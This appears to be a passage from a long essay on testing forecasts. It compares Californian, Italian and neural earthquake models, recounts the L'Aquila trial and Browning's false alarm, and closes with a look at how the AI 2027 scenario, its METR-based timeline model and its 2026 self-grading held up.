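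HKJ failed both the Poisson count test and the location test in that decade, and several of the earthquakes struck where it had assigned little probability. It was still the best guide available, since no rival was significantly more informative.

### Daily models and ETAS

HKJ's map never changes, so it cannot respond to a large earthquake. Daily models can. In ETAS, the clustering model introduced earlier, the rate at any place and moment is

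rate = background + sum of the contributions of all past earthquakes

Each earthquake's contribution grows exponentially with its magnitude, fades over time according to Omori's law and weakens with distance. Another model, STEP (Short-Term Earthquake Probability), uses similar rules but adjusts them to each aftershock sequence as it unfolds. Government agencies in several countries use these two kinds of model for their public forecasts.

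The 2026 study tested both kinds, along with several others. Between August 2007 and August 2018, the Californian centre produced 51,625 daily forecasts, and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. Of the 21 models examined, 15 passed the location test. Bayona and colleagues also measured each model's gain over a version of HKJ, calculating it per active cell so that several earthquakes in one cell counted only once.

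| Period | Earthquakes | Best daily model | Gain over HKJ | Roughly how many times the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2007 to Jan 2009 | 69 | STEP | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Jan 2009 to Sep 2010 | 214 | STEP and ETAS, nearly tied | 5.85 | 350 |
| Sep 2010 to Jul 2012 | 72 | New version of STEP, smaller region | 2.12 | 8 |
| Jul to Oct 2012 | 27 | STEP | 0.81, not significant | 2 |
| Jan 2013 to Jul 2016 | 131 | ETAS averaged with a formula-free model | 4.16 | 64 |
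| Oct 2016 to Aug 2018 | 38 | A version of ETAS | 1.91 | 7 |

These gains are far larger than those the hybrids had seemed to offer. They were largest in the period with two major aftershock sequences, because a model that includes the previous day's large earthquake can concentrate its probability around it. The gains shrank in mid-2012, when most of the activity was a swarm, a cluster with no dominant shock. Nine earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more struck on the swarm's first day.

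The models were much less useful for forecasting the large earthquakes. Every available model forecast too few earthquakes for the days of the magnitude 7.2 earthquake, the 2012 swarm and two other large earthquakes. Each forecast was issued at midnight, when the catalogue contained no sign of what would follow. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake, the models took about two more days to match the observed counts. In the two weeks after the other events, more than 80 percent of the models forecast daily counts consistent with those observed.

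A forecaster's good reputation did not guarantee a good forecast either. Kagan and Jackson's model was the only one to fail even the lenient count test. It forecast far fewer earthquakes than the 510 that occurred while it was running, and Bayona and colleagues recommended checking its code.

### The same contest in Italy

In Italy the leading models finished much closer together, and the winner depended on which score was used. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) compared five models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more for the coming week, using 5,514 days between 2005 and 2020. Two were versions of ETAS, one was of the STEP type, and two were weighted averages of those three. Lower scores are better.

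| Model | Poisson score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ETAS, first version | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| ETAS, second version | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| STEP type | 3.02 | 0.8465 |
| Average used in Italy's official system | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| Newer average | 2.69 | 0.8421 |

The newer average did best on the Poisson score, which is a version of the log score, and the first version of ETAS did best on squared error. Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a fair experiment has to choose one beforehand or report both. The STEP model came last on both. Brehmer and colleagues also found that several of the models were poorly calibrated.

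This comparison was only partly prospective. Bayona and colleagues' 2026 study reports that the official system's parameters date from April 2009, four years after the test period began. It also reports that the Italian forecasts have mostly agreed with later earthquakes, with two important exceptions. During a sequence in 2012, the STEP model concentrated its probability in too small an area. In 2016 and 2017, the models forecast too few earthquakes, presumably because the catalogue lacks many small aftershocks from the first days after a large shock.

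### Neural networks against ETAS

Machine learning looks well suited to this problem because catalogues now contain far more small earthquakes than older models were built to use. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast where aftershocks would occur, and it did much better than a standard calculation of stress changes in the rock. The following year Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its performance using a formula with two adjustable numbers, compared with the network's 13,451. The network's improvement was real, but it had been measured against a weak baseline.

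A similar problem affected the next generation of networks. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, examined five neural models. Earlier papers had reported that these models forecast earthquakes well, but had not compared any of them with ETAS. One widely used benchmark, based on Japanese earthquakes, had left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, although that period includes the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan. The benchmark also alternated training and test periods, so a model could learn from the aftershocks of earthquakes it would be tested on. This problem, known as data leakage, inflated the scores.

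Stockman and colleagues built a new benchmark from Californian catalogues, in which all the test earthquakes came after the training ones. None of the five models beat ETAS overall. Two could generate daily forecasts quickly enough for the CSEP tests. On the catalogue that USGS uses for aftershock forecasts, each model passed on the following share of days:

| Model | Count test | Location test |
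|---|---|---|
| ETAS | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| SMASH (neural) | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| DSTPP (neural) | 86.7% | 88.6% |

On a catalogue for southern California, DSTPP passed the location test on only 6.1 percent of days, against 88.3 percent for ETAS.

This doesn't show that neural networks are bad at forecasting earthquakes, because the five models received no magnitudes. A magnitude 7 counted the same as a magnitude 3, and some models looked back at only the last 20 earthquakes. They did relatively well in quiet periods and fell behind after large shocks, when magnitudes matter most. ETAS has known weaknesses too. It usually spreads aftershocks evenly in all directions, for example, although real ones tend to line up along faults.

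Combining neural networks with ETAS may work better. Zhang, Ke and colleagues fed ETAS forecasts into a neural network and reported that the combination forecast the number, size and location of aftershocks better than ETAS did (*A combining earthquake forecasting model between deep learning and Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence*, 2023). They illustrated this with three past earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. The RELM hybrids had also looked better than their rival on past earthquakes, so the combined model still needs a prospective test. None of the 21 models in the Californian evaluation was a neural network.

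### Why large earthquakes remain hard to test

The tests work because earthquakes of magnitude 4 or 5 are common. Sachs and colleagues estimated that California would have about one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in five years. At that rate, it would take 150 years to record 30. Even the tests on smaller earthquakes are slow. The daily forecasts ended in 2018, and the full evaluation appeared eight years later.

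Modellers therefore test on small earthquakes and hope that the results carry over to large ones. There is some support for this with location, since HKJ used magnitude 2 earthquakes to forecast magnitude 5 ones better than its rivals did. There is much less support with size. The new version of STEP was the only one of the 21 models to fail the stricter of two magnitude tests, most likely because it forecast more earthquakes between magnitude 6 and 7 than Gutenberg and Richter's rule would give. During the test, its region had 246 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, but none reached magnitude 6. Under the rule, about two of the 246 should have done so, though if earthquakes were independent, there would still be an 11 percent chance of none. Eight years of data therefore provided little evidence about whether large earthquakes are more common than the rule implies, which was the point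 in dispute at Parkfield.

When there are too few large earthquakes to test a forecast, forecasters sometimes compare it with other forecasts. *Exceedance Probabilities for Large Earthquakes From DIY Local Earthquake Ensemble Nowcasting* (2026) compares its probabilities with the official 30-year ones for Los Angeles and San Francisco, and treats their similarity as validation. Such a comparison can reveal a gross error, but two forecasts can agree and both be wrong. Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. If one forecast gives a 60 percent chance of a large earthquake in 30 years and another gives 40 percent, an earthquake would multiply the odds in favor of the first forecast by only 1.5.

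Some seismologists have argued that experiments like CSEP's are the wrong way to judge the official Californian forecasts, which insurers and building-code writers consult. Bray and Schoenberg replied that exempting these forecasts violates basic scientific principles. They are right that the official forecasts should face whatever tests are possible, including tests on smaller earthquakes. But even if a model passed at magnitude 5, its probability for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake would still depend mainly on its assumptions. Similarly, years of accurate forecasts of AI benchmark scores would be little evidence that the same forecaster's probability for a rare disaster is accurate.

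## L'Aquila and the cost of false reassurance

The probability of a large earthquake in a daily forecast can rise many times over after a burst of small shocks, but someone still has to decide what to tell people nearby. In the spring of 2009, a senior official told residents of L'Aquila, Italy, that a swarm of small shocks posed no danger. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. A court convicted seven experts and officials of manslaughter, and people around the world believed that their crime was failing to predict the earthquake.

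### From the first shocks to 6 April

Earthquake activity around L'Aquila increased in January 2009. A hazard map published in 2004 had already placed the area among the most dangerous in Italy. Residents felt many of the shocks, and schools evacuated several times.

In February Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, began issuing predictions based on radon, which he measured with detectors he had designed. Seismologists had never found radon to be a reliable precursor, but the media reported his warnings widely and some people left their towns. At least two of the predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, which interviewed Giuliani after the disaster, found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main shock. Government scientists correctly responded to him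 at the time that nobody had a validated method of prediction, that swarms were common in the region, and that a much larger earthquake remained unlikely.

On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 shock struck, the strongest so far. That day Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a regional official on a phone line tapped by investigators that he was sending experts to L'Aquila. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, Bertolaso wanted the experts' meeting to silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries, and called it a media operation. He said the experts would explain that a hundred magnitude 4 shocks were better than none, because they released energy and prevented a damaging one.

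Small shocks release too little energy for this theory to work. Each step in magnitude multiplies an earthquake's energy by about 10^1.5, or 32. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake that followed released about 10^(1.5 × 2.3), or 2,800, times as much energy as a magnitude 4 shock, so a hundred such shocks would have released less than 4 percent of its energy. Small shocks also make further shocks more likely, as ETAS assumes.

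Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, repeated the theory on television on 31 March. He said the scientific community had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". Accounts differ on when he said this, but Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that he recorded the interview a few hours before the experts met and it aired afterwards. Viewers could easily have taken his statement for the experts' conclusion, although the experts had not yet discussed the question when he recorded it.

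The Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on such hazards, met at 6.30 that evening. The minutes, which Blitz Quotidiano published, are more cautious than the interview. Enzo Boschi, the head of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), considered an earthquake like the one in 1703 unlikely in the short term but said nobody could rule it out absolutely. The geophysicist Claudio Eva said nobody could promise there would be no earthquakes, since L'Aquila was in an earthquake zone. Franco Barberi, the commission's vice-chairman, saw no reason to regard a sequence of small shocks as a precursor of a strong one.

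Some English versions of Barberi's statement say "sure precursor", but the Italian has no word for "sure". The added word makes the statement plainly true, since most swarms end without a large earthquake. The Italian could lead a listener to conclude, wrongly, that the swarm had no bearing on the danger. The minutes are also an imperfect record. They carry the date of the meeting, but Boschi later dismissed them as irrelevant because they were written up after the earthquake.

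Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 shock hit the city. People there customarily spent the night outdoors after a strong shock. Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L’Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, recounts how Vincenzo Vittorini discussed whether to go outside with his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter. He remembered the official statements that each shock made a large one less likely, and persuaded them to stay inside. The main shock came at 3.32 a.m. and their building collapsed, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

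### What the seven stood trial for

When prosecutors opened the case in 2010, scientific societies around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. The trial court agreed, but convicted the experts of assessing the risk carelessly and giving the public incomplete and misleading information about it. Scotti, in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, went through the judge's almost 1,000 pages of reasoning and found no statement that the experts could have predicted the earthquake or should have ordered an evacuation. Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, called the trial one of the most misunderstood events of recent times in its field.

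The prosecution's best argument was that if science cannot predict an earthquake, it cannot predict the absence of one either. Yet the judge found that some of the defendants had sounded certain that the swarm would end harmlessly. Italian law made the commission responsible for identifying risks, and its members knew that residents were waiting for their opinion. The minutes of their meeting included the claim that magnitudes were extremely unlikely to increase within the same sequence, and some of the experts gave very reassuring interviews afterward.

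To prove manslaughter, the prosecution also had to show that the reassurance had caused deaths. Relatives testified about what each victim had done after earlier shocks, whether the victim had heard the outcome of the meeting, and what changed afterwards. The judge rejected some of these claims, including one about an elderly woman who used to sleep near her door during earthquakes so she could get out quickly, because her roof fell too suddenly for that to have saved her. The convictions covered 29 of the more than 300 deaths.

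The defence replied that this causal link was unproven. According to Nature, its lawyers pointed out that nobody had published the meeting's minutes before the earthquake, so residents could not have acted on them. They also argued that the experts' opinions were scientifically correct and that the experts were not responsible for what De Bernardinis had said. Giulio Selvaggi, who ran the national earthquake centre, told the appeal court that he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in the highest hazard category.

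| Date | Court | Six experts | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2012 | Trial court | Guilty, six years each | Guilty, six years |
| 10 November 2014 | Appeal court | Acquitted | Guilty on 13 of 29 counts, two years, suspended |
| 20 November 2015 | Supreme court | Acquittals confirmed | Conviction left standing |

Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, reports that the interview helped the prosecution connect De Bernardinis with the victims' decisions. Romolo Como, the lead prosecutor on appeal, thought it simplistic to hold De Bernardinis and his department responsible for everything the public had heard. Residents shouted "shame" outside the courtroom. A year later, INGV announced that the supreme court had rejected all the appeals against the six acquittals.

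The appeal court seems to have been roughly right to uphold De Bernardinis's conviction and acquit the scientists. He told the public something specific and false, while most of what the scientists said, according to the minutes, was true. Jailing advisers for an incomplete assessment would also make others reluctant to advise at all. But the prosecution's criticism of the meeting is still valid, because residents had asked whether the shocks made them less safe, and no one in authority told them that they did.

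### Why a bad prediction is no evidence of safety

The authorities were right to reject Giuliani's predictions, but they mistakenly treated his lack of evidence as a reason for calm. A method with no skill is just as likely to raise an alarm when no earthquake is coming as when one is. Neither its alarms nor the discovery that it is worthless should change anyone's estimate of the danger. After Giuliani's false alarms, the probability of a large earthquake still depended on the swarm and the region's history.

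Jordan, who chaired the International Commission and opposed the prosecutions, thinks Giuliani distracted the authorities and drew them into giving a yes-or-no answer about whether a larger earthquake would strike. They could not know, and many residents took their reassuring answer as an "anti-alarm", a definite prediction that no large earthquake would occur. An anti-alarm needs as much support as an alarm. People could make the same mistake with AI. When a prediction of an AI disaster by a certain date fails, or proves to rest on a bad argument, that discredits the prediction, but the risk may be as high as before.

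Letting an official explain the science was a separate mistake. De Bernardinis was not a seismologist, and he attributed to scientists a theory that most of them reject. Bertolaso had also decided on the message before the experts met. Jordan's remedy is for scientific advisers to describe the hazard and leave civil authorities to weigh the drawbacks of precautions against those of doing nothing. At L'Aquila, the advisers took part in an event that the authorities had planned to reassure the public, so residents could not tell which statements were scientific findings and which were policy.

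### Browning's false alarm

False alarms do harm as well. In 1990 Iben Browning, an American business consultant who wrote about climate, gave a 50 percent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7 near New Madrid, Missouri, within two days of 3 December. He believed that the pull of the Sun and Moon would trigger it. The area had several great earthquakes in the winter of 1811 to 1812, so the location was plausible, but the date was not. USGS has since estimated a 25 to 40 percent chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake there in 50 years, or about one in 10,000 for a four-day window. Browning's figure was about 5,000 times higher.

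Browning's reputation rested partly on a story that he had predicted the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Reviewers checked a talk he gave shortly before that earthquake and found he had said only that he expected several large earthquakes around the world, without mentioning the San Francisco area. They also found that his earlier predictions had done no better than chance. In late September, a magnitude 4.7 shock in southeastern Missouri frightened people further. The national council that had approved the Parkfield forecast rejected Browning's forecast in October. By then newspapers and television had been repeating it for months, and many seismologists had kept quiet for fear of giving it more publicity.

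Schools in several states closed on the day, families left or kept their children at home, and television crews filled the town, but no earthquake came. Some of the money people had spent on insurance and on securing their homes was still useful, because the long-term danger is real. But the closures had no benefit, and people may take the next warning less seriously after a false alarm.

The absence of an earthquake was weak evidence against Browning. His forecast implied a 50 percent chance of no earthquake, and the baseline implied almost 100 percent, so the outcome only doubled the odds in favour of the baseline. His record and the large gap between his probability and the baseline were both available beforehand, and should have stopped the panic.

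### A hundredfold increase that stays below 1 percent

Seismologists later calculated what ETAS, a clustering model, would have forecast for L'Aquila on the day before the main shock. According to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, the model put the probability of an earthquake of that size at 5 to 25 times its usual level within an area of about 3,600 square kilometres. Within the roughly 100 square kilometres where the small shocks were happening, the probability was about 100 times its usual level, but even there it was far below 1 percent for the day.

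A rough calculation shows how both can be true. The commission reports that the largest earthquakes near L'Aquila recur every 500 to 2,000 years. If the interval is 1,000 years, the chance of one on an ordinary day is one in 365,000. A hundredfold increase makes it one in 3,650, or about 0.03 percent. If it stayed that high for a week, the chance of an earthquake that week would be about 0.19 percent. These figures are uncertain, since reasonable models can differ by a factor of ten, but even a tenfold increase would leave the weekly chance below 2 percent, too low to justify a prediction. Jordan estimated that an alarm would have been over 100 times as likely to be wrong as a decision not to raise one.

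California had faced a similar decision two weeks earlier. On 24 March 2009, a swarm near Bombay Beach, at the southern end of the San Andreas fault, produced a magnitude 4.8 shock. The state's earthquake advisory council met by telephone within four hours. Two of its members, Jordan, chair of the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, and Lucile Jones, who had studied Californian foreshocks in the 1980s, described its decision in a 2010 article. The council said the swarm might have raised the chance of a major San Andreas earthquake over the next several days to between 1 and 5 percent, which was 100 to 500 times the usual level. It said this chance would diminish rapidly. No major earthquake followed, which the council had considered the most likely outcome.

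The council was following a scale that scientists had drawn up in 1991:

| Alert level | Chance of a magnitude 7 or larger earthquake within three days |
|---|---|
| D | 0.1 to 1% |
| C | 1 to 5% |
| B | 5 to 25% |
| A | Over 25% |

By 2010 the fault had never reached level A and had reached level B only twice. Officials responded less consistently than the scale implied. A magnitude 4.1 shock near Bombay Beach in 2001 led to a formal state advisory, but the stronger 2009 shock, closer to the fault, did not.

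Japan now issues such statements to millions of people. On 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory about a possible great earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast. The agency said the chance was higher than normal, but that a great earthquake would not necessarily happen within any particular period. Officials put the chance for the following week at about one in several hundred, compared with about one in a thousand in an ordinary week. They asked people to carry on with daily life while checking evacuation routes, supplies and furniture. Some towns closed beaches, trains slowed on part of the coast, and the prime minister cancelled a foreign trip. The special precautions ended after a week without a great earthquake.

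In December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori in northern Japan, the agency issued the first advisory under a similar system for the northern coast. It put the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake within a week at about one in a hundred. Again, none came. The two outcomes don't show whether the probabilities were right, because checking them would take hundreds of advisories. But people who heard the advisories knew how large the danger was, how long it would last and what to do, and nobody had promised them safety.

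### What the International Commission recommended

The commission called this work operational earthquake forecasting, which means continually updating the probability of damaging earthquakes and publishing it through an official channel. The public should see the numbers in quiet periods as well as in a crisis, so that when the probability rises, people already know what is normal. Jordan advises agencies never to introduce a new kind of information during an emergency.

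Regular publication also makes rumours easier to deal with. After the 1992 Landers earthquake in California, a rumour spread for weeks that seismologists knew another large shock was coming and were hiding it to prevent panic. An official denial only seemed to confirm it. Such a rumour is harder to believe if anyone can look up the current forecast.

The commission recommended that an independent panel of experts interpret the forecasts, assess any predictions by outsiders, and report directly to the head of civil protection. It wanted the models tested continuously and prospectively against long-term forecasts, as in the CSEP experiments. It also wanted the authorities to decide beforehand what precautions they would take at each level of probability. Setting these thresholds in advance makes it harder for an official under pressure to choose a message first and look for scientific support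 afterwards.

None of the six countries the commission surveyed had a full system of this kind, and Jordan admitted that the Californian council he served on also fell short. The commission conceded that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to long-term ones. Strict building codes and reinforced old buildings protect people whether or not a swarm precedes the earthquake, and in L'Aquila they would probably have saved more lives than any announcement.

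### When a precaution is worth its cost

A chance of 0.19 percent may be worth acting on, depending on what the action costs. Let p be the probability of the earthquake, C the cost of a precaution, and L the loss that the precaution would prevent if the earthquake came. Taking the precaution costs C for certain and saves p × L on average, so it pays when

p > C / L

L includes only the avoidable part of the loss. Evacuating a town saves lives, for example, but it does nothing for the buildings.

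The table applies the rule to the weekly chance of 0.19 percent. The first three rows use estimates made for the Ferrara area of northern Italy after damaging earthquakes there in 2012. The last row is a hypothetical example in which a town of 70,000 people can evacuate for a week at 50 euros per person per day, which would save 300 lives, each valued at 3 million euros.

| Precaution | Cost (euros) | Avoidable loss (euros) | Pays above | Benefit per euro at 0.19% |
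|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a petrochemical site's stocks | 20,000 | 20 million | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Restocking emergency supplies | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.2% | 0.96 |
| Bringing in more soldiers and firefighters | 5,000 | 1 million | 0.5% | 0.38 |
| Evacuating the town for a week | 24.5 million | 900 million | 2.7% | 0.07 |

Without the swarm, the weekly chance would be about 0.002 percent, and each of these precautions would cost more than it saved. With the swarm, emptying the stocks saves more than it costs and restocking supplies roughly breaks even, but evacuation still costs about 14 times what it saves. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, analyzed L'Aquila in much more detail and similarly found that evacuation is rarely worth its cost. They recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil, where moving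 a person is most likely to save them.

In *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Woo (2017) warns that the probability and the ratio of loss to cost could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The difference between 1.9 and 0.96 in the table therefore means little. Evacuation would still fail if the probability were ten times higher, but would pass if the loss ratio were ten times higher too. Woo suggests sorting precautions into broad bands, with the firmest advice for those that seem to return more than ten times their cost.

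Woo also criticises seismologists for treating evacuation and doing nothing as the only choices. Less drastic options include earthquake drills, quick surveys of damaged buildings, extra instruments, and limits on dangerous industrial work. Telling people that the risk has gone up costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing even when the probability of an earthquake is very low. Residents of L'Aquila already took a simple precaution, spending the night outside after a strong shock, but the official reassurance persuaded some of them to give it up.

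Seismologists can estimate p, but they have no special authority over C and L, which depend on what people are willing to give up and what they most want to protect. Woo notes that a mother with young children will usually give up more to avoid a danger than a young man who enjoys risky sports. Given the same honest estimate of p, she might sleep in the car while he sleeps in bed, and both choices could be sensible.

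## AI 2027, a dated scenario graded by its authors

Seismologists can test a forecasting method on hundreds of moderate earthquakes while they wait for a large one. Someone who forecasts superhuman AI has only one event to wait for, but can write down what should happen before it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues did this in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to the end of 2027. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research, so each generation helps to build the next one faster. By March 2027 AI has taken over the company's coding, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent, or far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which people slow down and keep control.

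The scenario depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research. Sceptics object that research also needs computing power, which is harder to increase quickly. Scott Alexander answers, in a newsletter that Scene Wiki's *AI 2027* quotes, that about half of AI's growth since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If AI made algorithms improve ten times faster while computing power did not grow, overall progress would be five times faster.

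The authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they gave dates, benchmark scores and revenues that anyone could check. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, acknowledged in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this much detail makes the scenario as a whole less likely to come true. If ten independent details each have a 90 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. One wrong detail therefore can't refute the scenario, and the authors did not say how many would.

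The year in the title is also easy to misread. When writing began, the scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought as likely to be too late as too early. By publication, 2027 was only the authors' mode, or single most likely year, and their medians were later. They added a note about this to the website in November 2025. A critic had already pointed out in June that none of them had a median of 2027, so the note was not an excuse invented afterwards.

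### METR's time horizon

The forecast behind the scenario relied partly on data from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR times people on a range of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and works out how the models' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

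The best 80 percent horizon in early 2025 was about 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months in the most recent year. The forecasters chose a horizon at which AI would count as a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person, and extended the trend to estimate when AI would reach it.

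If growth is exponential, every doubling takes the same time T, and a starting horizon H₀ grows to

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

after a time t. The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to this and another 40 percent to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. In that case, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

They used 4.5 months for the first doubling. They disagreed about the final horizon, which Nikola Jurkovic set at a month and a half and Lifland at ten years. The table shows when each version reaches its final horizon, counting from April 2025 and taking a year as 2,000 working hours.

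| Horizon that counts | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling 10 percent faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | End of 2028 | Autumn 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

The choice of finishing line moves the date by more than two years if growth is steady, but by only eight months if growth accelerates, even though one line is 80 times as far away as the other. Steady growth at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months would reach Lifland's line in autumn 2034. The same measurements are therefore compatible with dates seven years apart, even before the model's later adjustments for AI speeding up research and for the time needed to make a superhuman coder cheap.

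The result also depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50 percent horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on typical internal tasks at AI companies. The same model's horizon could then be 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on the internal ones. If horizons double every four months, models would reach a given horizon nearly two years earlier on the easily checked tasks.

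### What a critic found and what the authors conceded

The most detailed criticism of the model came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* objects mainly to the accelerating curve. Its doublings can never take more than 45 months in total, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number. The starting horizon also has little effect on the most likely date for a superhuman coder. When a reader reran the simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, that date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

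An AI that could do any job, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the curve may well have to bend upwards at some point. The authors also argued that someone who can do a week's work needs few extra skills to do a year's. titotal doubted this, since tutorials and worked examples are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones. Even if the authors were right, their argument doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025, or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the one before. They originally entered the 10 percent figure without any margin of error, although it was among the most influential in the model.

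Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical run of their model. They also agreed they should have made clear how far they had adjusted some results by judgement. An updated version of the model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, with a 25 to 40 percent chance of one by the end of 2027. When another reader complained that they had tuned the numbers to fit their intuitions, Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent.

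The AI 2027 forecasters called their model the least bad one available and challenged critics to build a better one. A third party who reviewed the dispute in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also thought titotal had sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. It is fair to ask critics for an alternative, but the Californian earthquake map that remained the best guide after failing some of its tests had earned that position by forecasting new earthquakes better than its rivals did. The AI 2027 model had not yet outperformed any rival in this way, so people had little reason to trust its dates more than the judgement of the people who chose its inputs.

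Later data did not settle the argument about the curve. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. These figures are consistent with either an accelerating curve or a single step up to a faster, steady trend.

### The grading of February 2026

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, with 100 percent meaning on schedule and 50 percent meaning half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, puts the overall pace at about 65 percent.

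| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 points, from the best score at the time, 72, to 85. The actual score was 74.5, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth as much. Even at the end of 2025, the best score was only 81.

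One of the largest shortfalls was in uplift, or how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was 17 percent of what the authors had predicted. It added that the overall figure of 65 percent came mainly from measures less directly tied to what AI can do in practice, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue, which does reflect practical use, had since overtaken the scenario's projection.

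Part of the uplift shortfall came from a starting estimate that was too high. After the scenario appeared, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The scenario's authors then lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, and concluded that uplift had only reached their original starting level by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project (2026) suggested that counting this against the scenario was arguably too harsh, but it seems fair because the predicted dates depend on the starting point as much as on the speed of progress.

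The overall figure also depends on how the graders combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want these to dominate, so they grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a higher pace. The last column below shows when the scenario's 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027, would end at each pace.

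| Way of measuring | Pace | Scenario's end point |
|---|---|---|
| Categories combined | About 65% | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | End of 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | Mid-2028 |
| Time horizon only, against the published graph | 66% | Mid-2029 |
| Time horizon only, against the model's own curve | 104% | Late 2027 |

The graders had a sensible reason for using categories, and the choice lowered their own score, so it doesn't look self-serving. But if they had fixed the weights in April 2025, there would be one overall figure instead of three.

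The two time-horizon figures differ because the graph that titotal had questioned contained an error and rose faster than the model did. Horizons grew at 66 percent of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the model, chosen from the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The first figure is the better test of what the authors told the public, and the second is the better test of their reasoning. Unlike most forecasters, they published both figures and said which curve was wrong.

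The graders judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule, but some were easy. They admitted that one, a description of how companies train models to follow written principles, was already true when they published it. Others were loose enough to fit many outcomes. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written by a forecaster who had worked on the original timeline, lists "an unnerving number of parallels" with real events. The scenario said that coding practice would make AI a good hacker as a side effect, and Anthropic later described its Claude Mythos Preview model in much the same way. That is a good match, because the prediction named the cause as well as the result. FutureSearch also matched the scenario's sidelining of individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027 with the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, an entire company, in February 2026, though nobody would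 have accepted that reading of the prediction beforehand.

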